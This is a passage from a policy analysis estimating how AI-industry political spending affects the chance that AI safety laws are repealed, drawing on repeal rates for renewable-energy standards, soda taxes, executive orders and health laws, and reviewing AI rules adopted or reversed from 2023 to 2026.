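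Competitive races have their own selection problem. Donors send money to candidates in trouble, so a candidate who receives late money is more likely than average to lose, even if the money helps. Allies of Leading the Future spent $4 million on Darline Graham in the final weeks of her race in South Carolina. Trump had carried the state by 18 points, so a Republican needing that much money there suggests she was already in trouble. Her defeat shows that the money wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that the money had no effect.

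The Democratic wave is also enough to explain why Republicans backed by AI money lost. In all nine of White's defeats, the money had backed a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran (The Straits Times, *US midterms*). The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent more than $558 million and lost its top five races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI fight had backed them.

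The wave could also make a group look powerful. A super PAC funded by renewable energy companies attacked Republicans who had voted to repeal most of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that heavily subsidized clean energy. According to Holzman, in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*, the super PAC expects to have won 12 or 13 of its 18 races and has claimed credit for helping to produce the wave. Democrats would have taken some of those seats anyway.

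A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the money arrived, or with the results of similar candidates who got none. Even that test would be weak, because with only twelve races, luck alone would typically move the win rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and national swings push all the races the same way.

Primaries may be more informative because the candidates share a party. On election night, White's *Election results* counted 88 seats where crypto or AI groups had spent money in the primary. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but only 72 percent of their primary money was on the winning side, so they did worse where they spent more. This would be expected if they often spent small amounts on favorites. None of these win-loss records should change an analyst's estimate of the hazard rate much.

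### From dollars to a chance of reversal

To use the research in a cost-effectiveness estimate, an analyst has to turn induced spending into a change in the chance of reversal. One way is a contest function, which makes each side's chance of winning depend on how much it spends compared with the other:

Chance of reversal = X / (X + kY)

X is what the law's opponents spend, Y is what its defenders spend, and k is how many dollars of opposition it takes to offset one dollar of defense. If k is 1, a dollar has the same effect on either side. A higher k means the status quo has an advantage.

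X is Leading the Future's $54 million, and Y is Public First's $63 million. Without the $9 million induced in the middle case, X would have been $45 million. If each side's dollars count equally, the extra $9 million raises the chance of reversal from 45/108 (41.7 percent) to 54/117 (46.2 percent), an increase of 4.5 percentage points.

But this would mean that AI laws face nearly even odds of reversal in every two-year election cycle, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that without the induced money the law had a 10 percent chance of reversal per cycle, roughly the 5 percent a year of earlier examples. That requires a k of about 6.4. The extra $9 million then raises the chance by 1.8 points, to 11.8 percent.

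The other way is to apply Meng and Rode's result directly. In their study, $700 million of lobbying moved the outcome by 13 points, or about $54 million per point. At that rate, $9 million would move it by 0.17 points.

Kang's price is far lower, at $3 million or more for 1.2 points. The table applies all of these to the same spending, in the middle case and the high case of $33 million. The second row starts from a 10 percent chance of reversal in both cases.

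| Method | Added chance of reversal, $9 million induced | Added chance of reversal, $33 million induced |
|---|---|---|
| Contest function, equal footing | 4.5 points | 21 points |
| Contest function, status quo advantage | 1.8 points | 12 points |
| Kang's price | 3.6 points at most | 13 points at most |
| Meng and Rode's price | 0.17 points | 0.6 points |

In the middle case, the highest figure is about 27 times the lowest. Each figure covers two years, so the annual hazard rate rises by about half that amount. For the hypothetical law with a 5 percent hazard, an increase of 4.5 points per cycle would shorten its expected life by about nine months, a loss worth $7.5 million. At 1.8 points, the loss is under four months, or about $3 million. At Meng and Rode's estimate, it is eleven days, or $0.3 million.

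The choice of method therefore matters more than the disputed amount of induced spending. At Meng and Rode's rate, even $33 million would reduce the law's value by only about $1.1 million, far less than the reduction from $9 million in the equal contest.

None of the methods is clearly right. Meng and Rode's estimate probably understates what the first few million dollars buy, because it is an average over a $700 million fight in which most of the money came after the easy gains. That total also includes spending by both sides. The expected losers spent less than half of it, so their dollars must have bought at least twice as much as the table shows, unless the bill's supporters were hurting their own cause. On the other hand, the companies were defending the status quo, and the spending is measured in dollars from nearly 20 years ago.

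Kang's price is for one group lobbying unopposed on mostly obscure provisions. It may apply to a quiet amendment to an AI law, but not to a widely covered attempt at preemption. Scaling it up to $33 million also ignores diminishing returns.

The contest function with a status quo advantage has the most sensible form, but its result depends on the 10 percent figure used as an input. It also assumes that each side's influence is proportional to its spending. If influence instead grows with the square root of spending, the effect in the equal contest falls from 4.5 points to 2.3.

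One rough check on all of these figures is to assume, as Kang does, that an industry spends sensibly and stops when the last dollar brings back only a dollar. If getting rid of a law is worth $500 million to AI companies, $9 million of extra spending should then buy about 1.8 points, as in the second row of the table. If it is worth $10 billion, the industry will keep spending until $9 million buys less than a tenth of a point. But Leading the Future's few large donors may not be calculating their returns at all.

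A more serious problem is that most of the $54 million went to elections, while Kang's and Meng and Rode's prices are for lobbying. An ad for a safe incumbent in Florida doesn't influence a bill the way a lobbyist in a committee room does. Since general election ads persuade almost nobody, most of the midterm money probably affected existing laws less than the table suggests, apart from whatever access and fear it bought. For lack of anything better, I would use a range of about 0.2 to 2 points per cycle for $9 million and put election spending near the bottom.

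All of these calculations hold the defenders' spending fixed, but it may have changed with the industry's. If Public First's spending was proportional to the industry's, the ratio between the two sides would have been the same without the induced $9 million, so the contest function would give the same chance of reversal. The only cost of that counter-mobilization would then be the extra $10.5 million that the law's defenders had to spend.

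## How often are enacted rules repealed after organized opposition?

Several of the estimates above assumed that a law has a 10 percent chance of reversal in each two-year election cycle, or about 5 percent a year. This is probably too high for most statutes. Well-funded industries opposed state renewable-energy standards and local soda taxes after enactment, and governments have reversed these laws at a rate of 1 to 2 percent a year. Executive orders that the other party dislikes are reversed several times faster. These rates exclude federal preemption, which is a separate risk for state laws.

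### Turning a share into a yearly rate

Suppose legislators repeal 20 percent of a group of laws within ten years. Dividing 20 by 10 gives 2 percent a year, but each year's repeals come out of a shrinking number of surviving laws, so the hazard rate is slightly higher:

h = −ln(1 − share) / years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a share of 20 percent, −ln(0.8) is 0.223, and dividing by ten years gives a hazard rate of 2.2 percent a year. The correction matters more when legislators repeal many laws. If they repeal half the laws in ten years, the hazard rate is 6.9 percent a year, rather than the 5 percent you get by dividing the share by ten. If they repeal 90 percent, it is 23 percent rather than 9.

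The formula works only if every law could have been reversed over the same number of years. For laws of different ages, an analyst can divide the number of reversals by the total number of years the laws were in force. Three reversals in 100 law-years give a hazard rate of 3 percent per year.

With no reversals, this method gives a rate of zero, which is too low for laws this recent. Five laws that have each lasted two years provide only ten law-years of data. Even if the true hazard rate were 30 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance that all five were still in force.

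### What counts as the end of a law

In 2010, political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a study of federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik, who studies policy backlash, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that they found a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs change substantially or end within a decade.

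That figure is much too high for a reversal rate, because it counts programs that Congress restructures as well as those it abolishes. It is a better estimate of how often programs are either reversed or seriously diluted.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) uses a still broader definition, measuring how long significant federal laws last before Congress changes the original bargain in either direction. Under this definition, an AI law would "end" whether the legislature added stricter testing or removed testing altogether. Maltzman and Shipan argue that the politics of the year of enactment affect a law's stability, particularly divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. That may help an analyst compare two bills, but a rate that counts changes in either direction isn't a hazard rate for reversal.

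Jordan Ragusa's work on landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006 comes closer. He counted a law as repealed when Congress repealed at least one major provision, according to Good Authority, a political science blog. A law's chance of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and fell after that. In *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (LegBranch, 2010), Ragusa applied this result to the new Affordable Care Act and concluded that the law would be most at risk about a decade later.

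When a given share of laws is repealed within a fixed period, the laws last longer on average if the risk of repeal rises over time than if it stays constant. If 20 percent of laws are repealed within ten years at a constant risk, the average law is in force for 9.0 of those years. If the risk starts at zero and rises linearly, the average is 9.3 years. So if an AI rule will be obsolete in a decade anyway, the peak in Ragusa's curve comes too late to shorten its useful life much.

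Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled the major repeals in Congress over more than 130 years. They found that repeals spike when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1994. A law's risk of repeal therefore depends on who controls Congress as well as on the law's age.

Ragusa and Birkhead's dataset in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* lists repeals from 1877 to 2012 but leaves out the laws that survived, so calculating the share repealed requires a separate count of the laws passed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Congress passed 680 major laws in that time and repealed 90 of them, or 13 percent. If those laws had been at risk of repeal for 60 years on average, the hazard rate would be about 0.2 percent a year.

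Executive orders are better documented, because each one is numbered and the government publishes a list of revocations. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, analyzed how long orders lasted between 1937 and 2013. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected her data and extended them to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of them, excluding ceremonial orders such as those that create medals.

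Lowande and Poznansky also found that an order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the presidential term after the one in which it was signed, or 2.9 percent a year over four years. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was signed when one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

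If the average order had been on the books for 50 years, a 26 percent share revoked would imply a risk of revocation of only 0.6 percent a year. An analyst who used that figure for a new and controversial order would badly underestimate its risk.

Revoking an order doesn't always change policy. One executive order that President Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of all revocations in Thrower's data, according to Lowande and Poznansky's supplementary material. The White House called all of them obsolete or inactive. Most revocations came from presidents of the same party as the president who signed the original order, and in 29 percent of cases the president who signed the order also revoked it. Thrower's statistical models are also fragile, since adding or removing control variables can change an effect from positive to negative. The most robust finding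 is that disagreement between presidents affects whether orders are revoked.

Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, the source of the early decline in a win's effect described above, covers the longest period. He tracked more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that failed.

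If about 20 percent of the winning proposals were no longer in place after 100 years, the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year. This is a low estimate because policies that voters repealed and later restored count as in place. The gap between winning and losing proposals shrank from 100 points to about 40, a rate of 0.9 percent a year. Losing proposals that passed later account for more of that change than winning proposals that did not last.

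The 0.2 percent figure is probably too low for an AI safety law. Freitas-Groff's best explanation for persistence is that people stop thinking about a policy once the vote is over, and he found less persistence where a policy could be expected to attract more interest afterwards. Interest in AI is more likely to grow than fade. He also found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which suggests that wins on negotiable questions don't last as long, and the strength of an AI safety law is highly negotiable.

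### Renewable-energy standards

None of those studies separates laws that met organized opposition from laws that nobody fought. Particular policies make that easier.

By 2010, about 30 US states had binding renewable-energy standards, which require utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. In her 2020 book *Short Circuiting Policy*, political scientist Leah Stokes describes how utilities and fossil fuel companies fought clean energy laws after enactment. She calls the gap between what groups expect a law to do when it passes and what it actually does the "fog of enactment." Opponents who had underestimated a standard began to organize against it once its effects became clear, which fits the rising risk of repeal that Ragusa found in Congress.

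West Virginia repealed its renewable portfolio standard in 2015, Kansas made its standard voluntary the same year, and Montana repealed its own in 2021. Three out of 30 standards in eleven years is a hazard rate of about 1 percent per year.

This rate leaves out standards that were weakened but not repealed, such as Ohio's. The legislature froze the state's standard for two years in 2014. A 2019 law then cut the final target from 12.5 percent of electricity to 8.5 percent and ended the requirement after 2026. The law also subsidized nuclear plants owned by a former subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy had secretly funneled about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House. Counting Ohio as a fourth reversal would raise the rate to 1.3 percent, but "dilution" describes the cut more accurately.

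The reversal in Kansas had less effect than it might appear. By 2015 the state's utilities had built enough wind power to largely meet the 20 percent target, and the turbines kept running after the legislature dropped the requirement. Many other states raised their targets over the same period. Those increases would count as changes under Maltzman and Shipan's method, although a donor would consider them successes.

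### Soda taxes

Between 2015 and 2018, seven US cities and one county began collecting taxes on sugary drinks. The beverage industry campaigned against them. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began collecting a tax of one cent per ounce in August 2017. The county board voted to repeal it about ten weeks later, after the beverage industry and Michael Bloomberg, who supported the tax, spent heavily on competing advertisements.

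The other seven taxes were still in force at the end of 2024. By then, the eight taxes had been in force for a combined total of about 55 years, with one reversal, which gives a hazard rate of 1.8 percent per year. Because this estimate rests on a single reversal, the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher.

The industry did more damage by stopping later taxes. In 2018, beverage companies backed a California ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for any new local tax. Because cities depend on such taxes, legislators gave in and banned new local soda taxes through 2030, and the companies withdrew the measure. Washington State voters approved a similar ban that November.

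California's four existing city soda taxes survived the state's ban on new ones, and Seattle's survived Washington's. But for several years, the bans kept other cities in both states from passing their own. An analyst who looked only at the repeal rate would miss this and conclude that counter-mobilization had done almost no harm. California's ban weakened in 2023, when a state appeals court struck down its main penalty, and Santa Cruz voters passed a new soda tax the next year.

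### Two federal health laws

President Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in July 1988. It protected older Americans from very large hospital bills and added coverage for prescription drugs. Congress repealed most of it in late 1989, even though entitlement programs are among the hardest to repeal (Econlib, *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*).

The law charged older people for their own new benefits. Those with higher incomes owed an extra tax of up to $800 in 1989, but the drug coverage wasn't due to start until 1991. Many of those who would pay the most already had private insurance that covered similar costs. In August 1989, angry retirees surrounded Dan Rostenkowski's car as he left a meeting in Chicago. He chaired the House committee that wrote tax law.

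Opponents of the Affordable Care Act had more time and money but achieved less. According to Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*, Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against it before winning control of Congress and the White House, then failed to repeal most of it in 2017. By then, millions of people had insurance through the law, hospitals and insurers had organized their businesses around it, and many states, including some with Republican governors, were receiving federal money to expand Medicaid.

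Whether the Affordable Care Act survived depends on what counts as a repeal. Congress reduced the penalty for not having insurance to zero in a tax law passed in December 2017, and repealed three of the act's taxes in 2019. Ragusa's definition counts the 2017 change as a repeal, which came within eight years of the act's passage and before the peak he had predicted. If a repeal requires Congress to remove the act's main duties, the act was still in force after fifteen years.

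Congress also withheld money without changing the law. The act promised to compensate insurers that lost money in the first three years of its new insurance marketplaces, 2014 to 2016, but from the end of 2014 Congress barred the government from using other funds to pay them. The insurers received only a fraction of what they were owed until the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 2020. A dataset of repeals would miss this, as it would miss a legislature that left an AI safety law in place but gave its enforcement office no staff.

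### When opponents win

Three conditions in Patashnik's work help distinguish the laws that lasted from those that did not. A law is in more danger when an organized group can easily see what the law costs it, when the benefits are spread so thinly that few people will defend them, and when companies and governments have invested little in complying. In *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*, Patashnik concludes that politicians have to think about how to make a law last as well as how to pass it.

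Cook County's tax fits the first two conditions well. Retailers added it at the register, where it came to about 68 cents on a two-liter bottle, and the money went mainly to close a gap in the county's budget. Philadelphia's tax was higher, at 1.5 cents an ounce, but the city charged it to distributors and used much of the money for free preschool. Parents and preschool providers therefore had a reason to defend it, and the tax survived. Other differences may have mattered too. For example, unhappy voters in Cook County could also complain about a recent increase in the county sales tax.

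For older Americans, the costs of catastrophic coverage were immediate, and the benefits were either delayed or duplicated coverage they already had. But the law doesn't fit Patashnik's second condition well. Many of its beneficiaries belonged to the groups fighting over it, so they weren't a scattered, unorganized public, and they chose not to defend the law when they could have.

The third condition has some statistical support. Lowande and Poznansky separated executive orders that move, release or assign government property or staff from orders that mostly set rules for the future. Presidents revoked 21 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second. A president gains less from revoking an order to sell land once the land is sold. However, the comparison is based on what the orders were written to do, and Lowande and Poznansky classified nearly two-thirds of them by searching for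 phrases in their titles.

A private company that has already paid to comply with a law saves less from its repeal, and might even want competitors to bear the same cost. Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* contrasts airline deregulation, which changed the industry so much that nobody could easily restore the old system, with the 1986 tax reform, which removed many tax breaks but left the groups that wanted them free to ask for new ones.

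By these standards, a typical AI safety law is fairly vulnerable to reversal. A few developers pay for it and know exactly what it requires. The public gets a small reduction in risk that nobody can see, and writing a safety plan doesn't commit a company to much. A law that led developers to build testing teams, or gave insurers and outside auditors a business to protect, should be harder to reverse. However, low compliance costs give developers less to gain from reversal.

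The conditions are only a rough guide to which laws get repealed. A historian who already knows that a law was repealed can usually find a visible cost to explain it, and Ohio cut its standard even though wind developers had already invested there.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Famous laws can make repeal seem rarer or more common than it is. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programs are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and don't see the programs that ended. By contrast, most people who know about catastrophic coverage know about it because Congress repealed it so quickly. A sample of only that law and Cook County's tax would show a reversal rate of 100 percent within two years.

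Even a systematic list can have this problem. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* explains that Ragusa and Birkhead searched historical newspapers and reference books because no government publication catalogs major repeals. Repeals that drew little attention are less likely to appear in such sources, so the list might omit changes such as the removal of one duty from a technical law.

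Soda taxes and renewable standards avoid much of this selection bias because an analyst can list every law of the kind, including little-known ones. Such a list still omits laws that legislators never passed because they feared a fight. Utilities, like AI companies, are powerful in state capitals, but renewable standards differ from AI rules in that they created a wind and solar industry that lobbied to keep them.

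Executive orders belong in a separate group. Most are routine and last for decades, but a president can revoke contested ones within a day. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including Biden's 2023 order on AI. The rescission order described these revocations as "the first of many steps" (Federal Register, 2025), and a later order rescinded more, as recorded in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

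Biden signed 162 executive orders. The 78 items on the first day's revocation list included some memoranda, so the list covered at most 48 percent of those orders. That upper limit is far above the historical average of 11 percent over a whole term. The average would be the wrong estimate for an order that the next president has promised to revoke.

Estimates of the hazard rate can depend heavily on whether they are based on contested or ordinary laws. Suppose the average statute has a hazard rate of 1 percent, and the fifth of statutes that meet organized opposition after enactment account for four-fifths of all reversals. The contested laws then have a hazard rate of 4 percent and the others 0.25 percent. These shares are invented, but the difference between the rates is plausible.

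For the hypothetical law worth $10 million a year, a ten-point gain in the chance of passing would be worth $8.2 million at the higher repeal rate and $9.9 million at the lower one, a difference of about $1.6 million. Not all of that difference belongs in the backlash term, because laws that attract opponents may be costlier or worse drafted than other laws, and so more likely to be repealed for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

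### Hazard rates by type of rule

These ranges are judgments based on the evidence above, for rules that face organized opposition unless the table says otherwise. They exclude preemption.

| Type of rule | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| Executive order that the other party opposes | 6–15% on average |
| Law that charges many voters visibly, in its first two years | 5–15% |
| State or local law opposed mainly by an industry | 1–4% |
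| Federal statute, loss of its main duties | 0.5–2% |
| Federal statute, loss of at least one major provision | 3–5% |
| Close referendum win, opposed or not | 0.2–1% |

The range for executive orders comes from the chance that the White House changes party. If that chance is 50 percent at the next election and the new president would revoke 40 percent of such orders, the risk is 20 percent over a four-year term, or 5.6 percent a year. If the new president would revoke 90 percent of them, the risk is 15 percent a year. Nearly all of this risk comes when a new president takes office, so an order signed a year before an election may be in force for only about a year, whatever the average annual rate.

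Repeal rates are hardest to judge for laws with visible charges. One of the eight soda taxes was repealed in its first two years, which works out to 6.7 percent a year. The repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act justifies only a slightly higher estimate, because the law is well known for having failed. Most AI safety laws don't belong in this group because voters receive no bill for them, though a tax on AI subscriptions would belong.

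For state laws opposed by an industry, the renewable standards suggest a repeal rate of 1 percent and the soda taxes nearly 2 percent. The upper end of the range is higher because interest in AI is growing and a young law has not yet passed through the decade when repeal is most likely. Two percent is a reasonable middle value, well below the 5 percent in the earlier examples.

Federal statutes are probably a little safer from complete repeal, because a repeal has to get through the House, the Senate and usually the president. No good count of contested federal laws exists to confirm this. Opponents have a much better chance of removing one important provision. The estimated range for that is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Berry, Burden and Howell found, but its lower end is below theirs because their figure also includes changes that a program's supporters might welcome.

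Referendum wins have the lowest repeal rates, but the low end of their range comes from a century of measures that mostly faded from public attention. An AI measure that companies kept fighting would belong near the top of that range, or in the row for state laws.

For any state law, the risk of federal preemption should be counted separately from the risk of repeal. If Congress has a 10 percent chance of overriding the law in each two-year term, preemption adds a hazard of 5.3 percent a year. A law with a 2 percent annual hazard of repeal by its own legislature then faces a total of about 7 percent, and the value of the ten-point gain falls from $9.1 million to $7.2 million. The wording of the federal statute also matters. California's soda tax ban let existing taxes stand, but a federal ban on state AI laws might not spare those already enacted.

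## What has happened to AI safety rules since 2023?

Governments adopted seven major AI rules between October 2023 and the summer of 2026, and had reversed two by early December 2026. That is a reversal rate of 23 percent a year, more than ten times the rate for renewable-energy standards or soda taxes. But one of the two reversed rules was an executive order that the next president had promised to cancel, and the seven rules had existed for a combined total of less than nine years.

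Some of the seven are general AI rules, which deal with everyday harms such as biased hiring software and can apply to thousands of businesses. Others target catastrophic risk, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and apply only to the few companies that train the most powerful models (frontier models). General rules have lost most of their value after enactment, while catastrophic-risk rules have lost most of theirs before being enacted.

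### The 2023 order and California's two bills

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. It also required companies to report safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that many later bills copied.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The AI safety institute that the Biden administration set up alongside the order still tests models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

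Once elected, Trump would almost certainly have cancelled Biden's executive order on AI without any industry campaign. He had promised to do so in December 2023. AI investors also disliked the order, but Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz did not endorse Trump until July 2024, after the Republican platform had repeated his promise.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, after a campaign against it led by Andreessen Horowitz. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, so it would cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones.

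That was a reasonable criticism of the drafting, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to large models. The bigger difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days. They don't have to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down.

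SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and nobody has weakened it since. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) approves of the law's light touch but points out that a company can comply by publishing a document from which readers learn very little. His example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which published a short framework written in general terms.

A count of reversals leaves out the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53, because SB 1047 was vetoed and never became a rule. If industry pressure caused the veto, that pressure may have set advocates back more in California than any repeal has since.

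### New York, Illinois, Connecticut and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after lawmakers agreed to change it, and signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The legislature passed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. It also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

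The law's coverage also changed. The text Hochul signed in December applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). In the final law, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

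The final law is stronger than California's in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. They must also send a new state office quarterly summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The threshold for a catastrophe also fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

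AI companies lobbied to weaken New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future was running ads against the bill's sponsor while Governor Hochul negotiated. But Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* quotes her calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." Matching California could account for most of the cuts to the bill, including the lower fine for a first violation. In that case, some of the cuts resulted from the veto of California's SB 1047, because Hochul was copying the law that replaced it.

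Hochul has not backed away from AI regulation since. In September 2026 she announced the new office's first full-time hire and said the state might require a "kill switch" for AI models (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The act's main duties begin on January 1, 2027.

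Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by July it was law but not yet in effect. It adds outside audits to the duties that California and New York impose. Bullock thinks the audit section is well designed but doubts that Illinois can make it work. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will have an incentive to be lenient, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write stricter standards.

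Connecticut's SB 5 is a general AI law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed it at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Among failed catastrophic-risk bills, it has the clearest link to a specific act of opposition,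 though that opposition came from the federal government rather than a company. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### Colorado's replacement and Europe's delay

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Businesses using such systems would have had to assess their impact, run risk-management programs and tell consumers when AI was involved.

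Very soon after Colorado enacted its AI law, technology companies and Governor Jared Polis said it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* gives the later history. In 2025, legislators couldn't agree on amendments and delayed the start date from February to June 2026. Polis convened a working group that fall. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state's attorney general that paused enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

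The replacement drops the impact assessments and risk-management programs. Businesses must still tell people before using an automated system in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, people can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a human review, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the state won't enforce it until the state writes detailed rules and the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

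Colorado's rewrite of its AI law was a reversal because legislators removed the main duties, though it could reasonably be called dilution instead. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says that Colorado "has not abandoned AI regulation" and describes the new law as narrower and easier to put into practice.

The industry argues that this corrected a bad law, and some consumer advocates had also criticized the original. The replacement exempts low-stakes uses such as advertising and scheduling, but it removes the exemption for small businesses.

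A cost-effectiveness estimate can allow for this by subtracting a law's compliance costs from its benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original law would have delivered $50 million a year in benefits at a cost of $40 million, and the replacement delivers $30 million at a cost of $5 million. The replacement then raises the law's net value from $10 million a year to $25 million. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would dispute the benefits figure, since it says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

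Governor Polis's working group came months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit didn't start the rewrite, though it may have made legislators hurry. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law As The FTC Signals A New Federal* attributes the repeal to concern about compliance costs. That concern is hard to separate from counter-mobilization, since businesses organized against the law because of those costs. But Polis had his own doubts from the beginning, so some rewrite was likely even with less lobbying.

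The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models that August. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems such as those used in hiring will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The amendments also added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented.

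A 16-month delay removes about 13 percent of the value of a rule that would matter for ten years, or 27 percent if it would matter for only five. More than 40 European companies publicly asked for a pause in 2025, and the US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules. The technical standards for compliance were also late, so some delay was likely anyway, though the lobbying may have made it longer. The postponement didn't apply to the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, the part of the act most similar to US catastrophic-risk laws.

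### The attempt to override every state at once

A federal override of state AI laws could do more damage than all of these losses together. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium would have put almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from a budget bill. A second attempt that year, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

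On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, eight days later.

The White House followed with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave states their general laws protecting children and consumers. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework also opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment had killed the moratorium, was by then sponsoring a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and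 artists. Her change of position suggests that some senators had objected mainly to getting nothing in return for preemption.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The statement wouldn't be binding, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the FTC's theory or on a task force lawsuit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

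Meanwhile, members of Congress were offering more in exchange for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

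Two technology trade groups supported the draft, and opponents included the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

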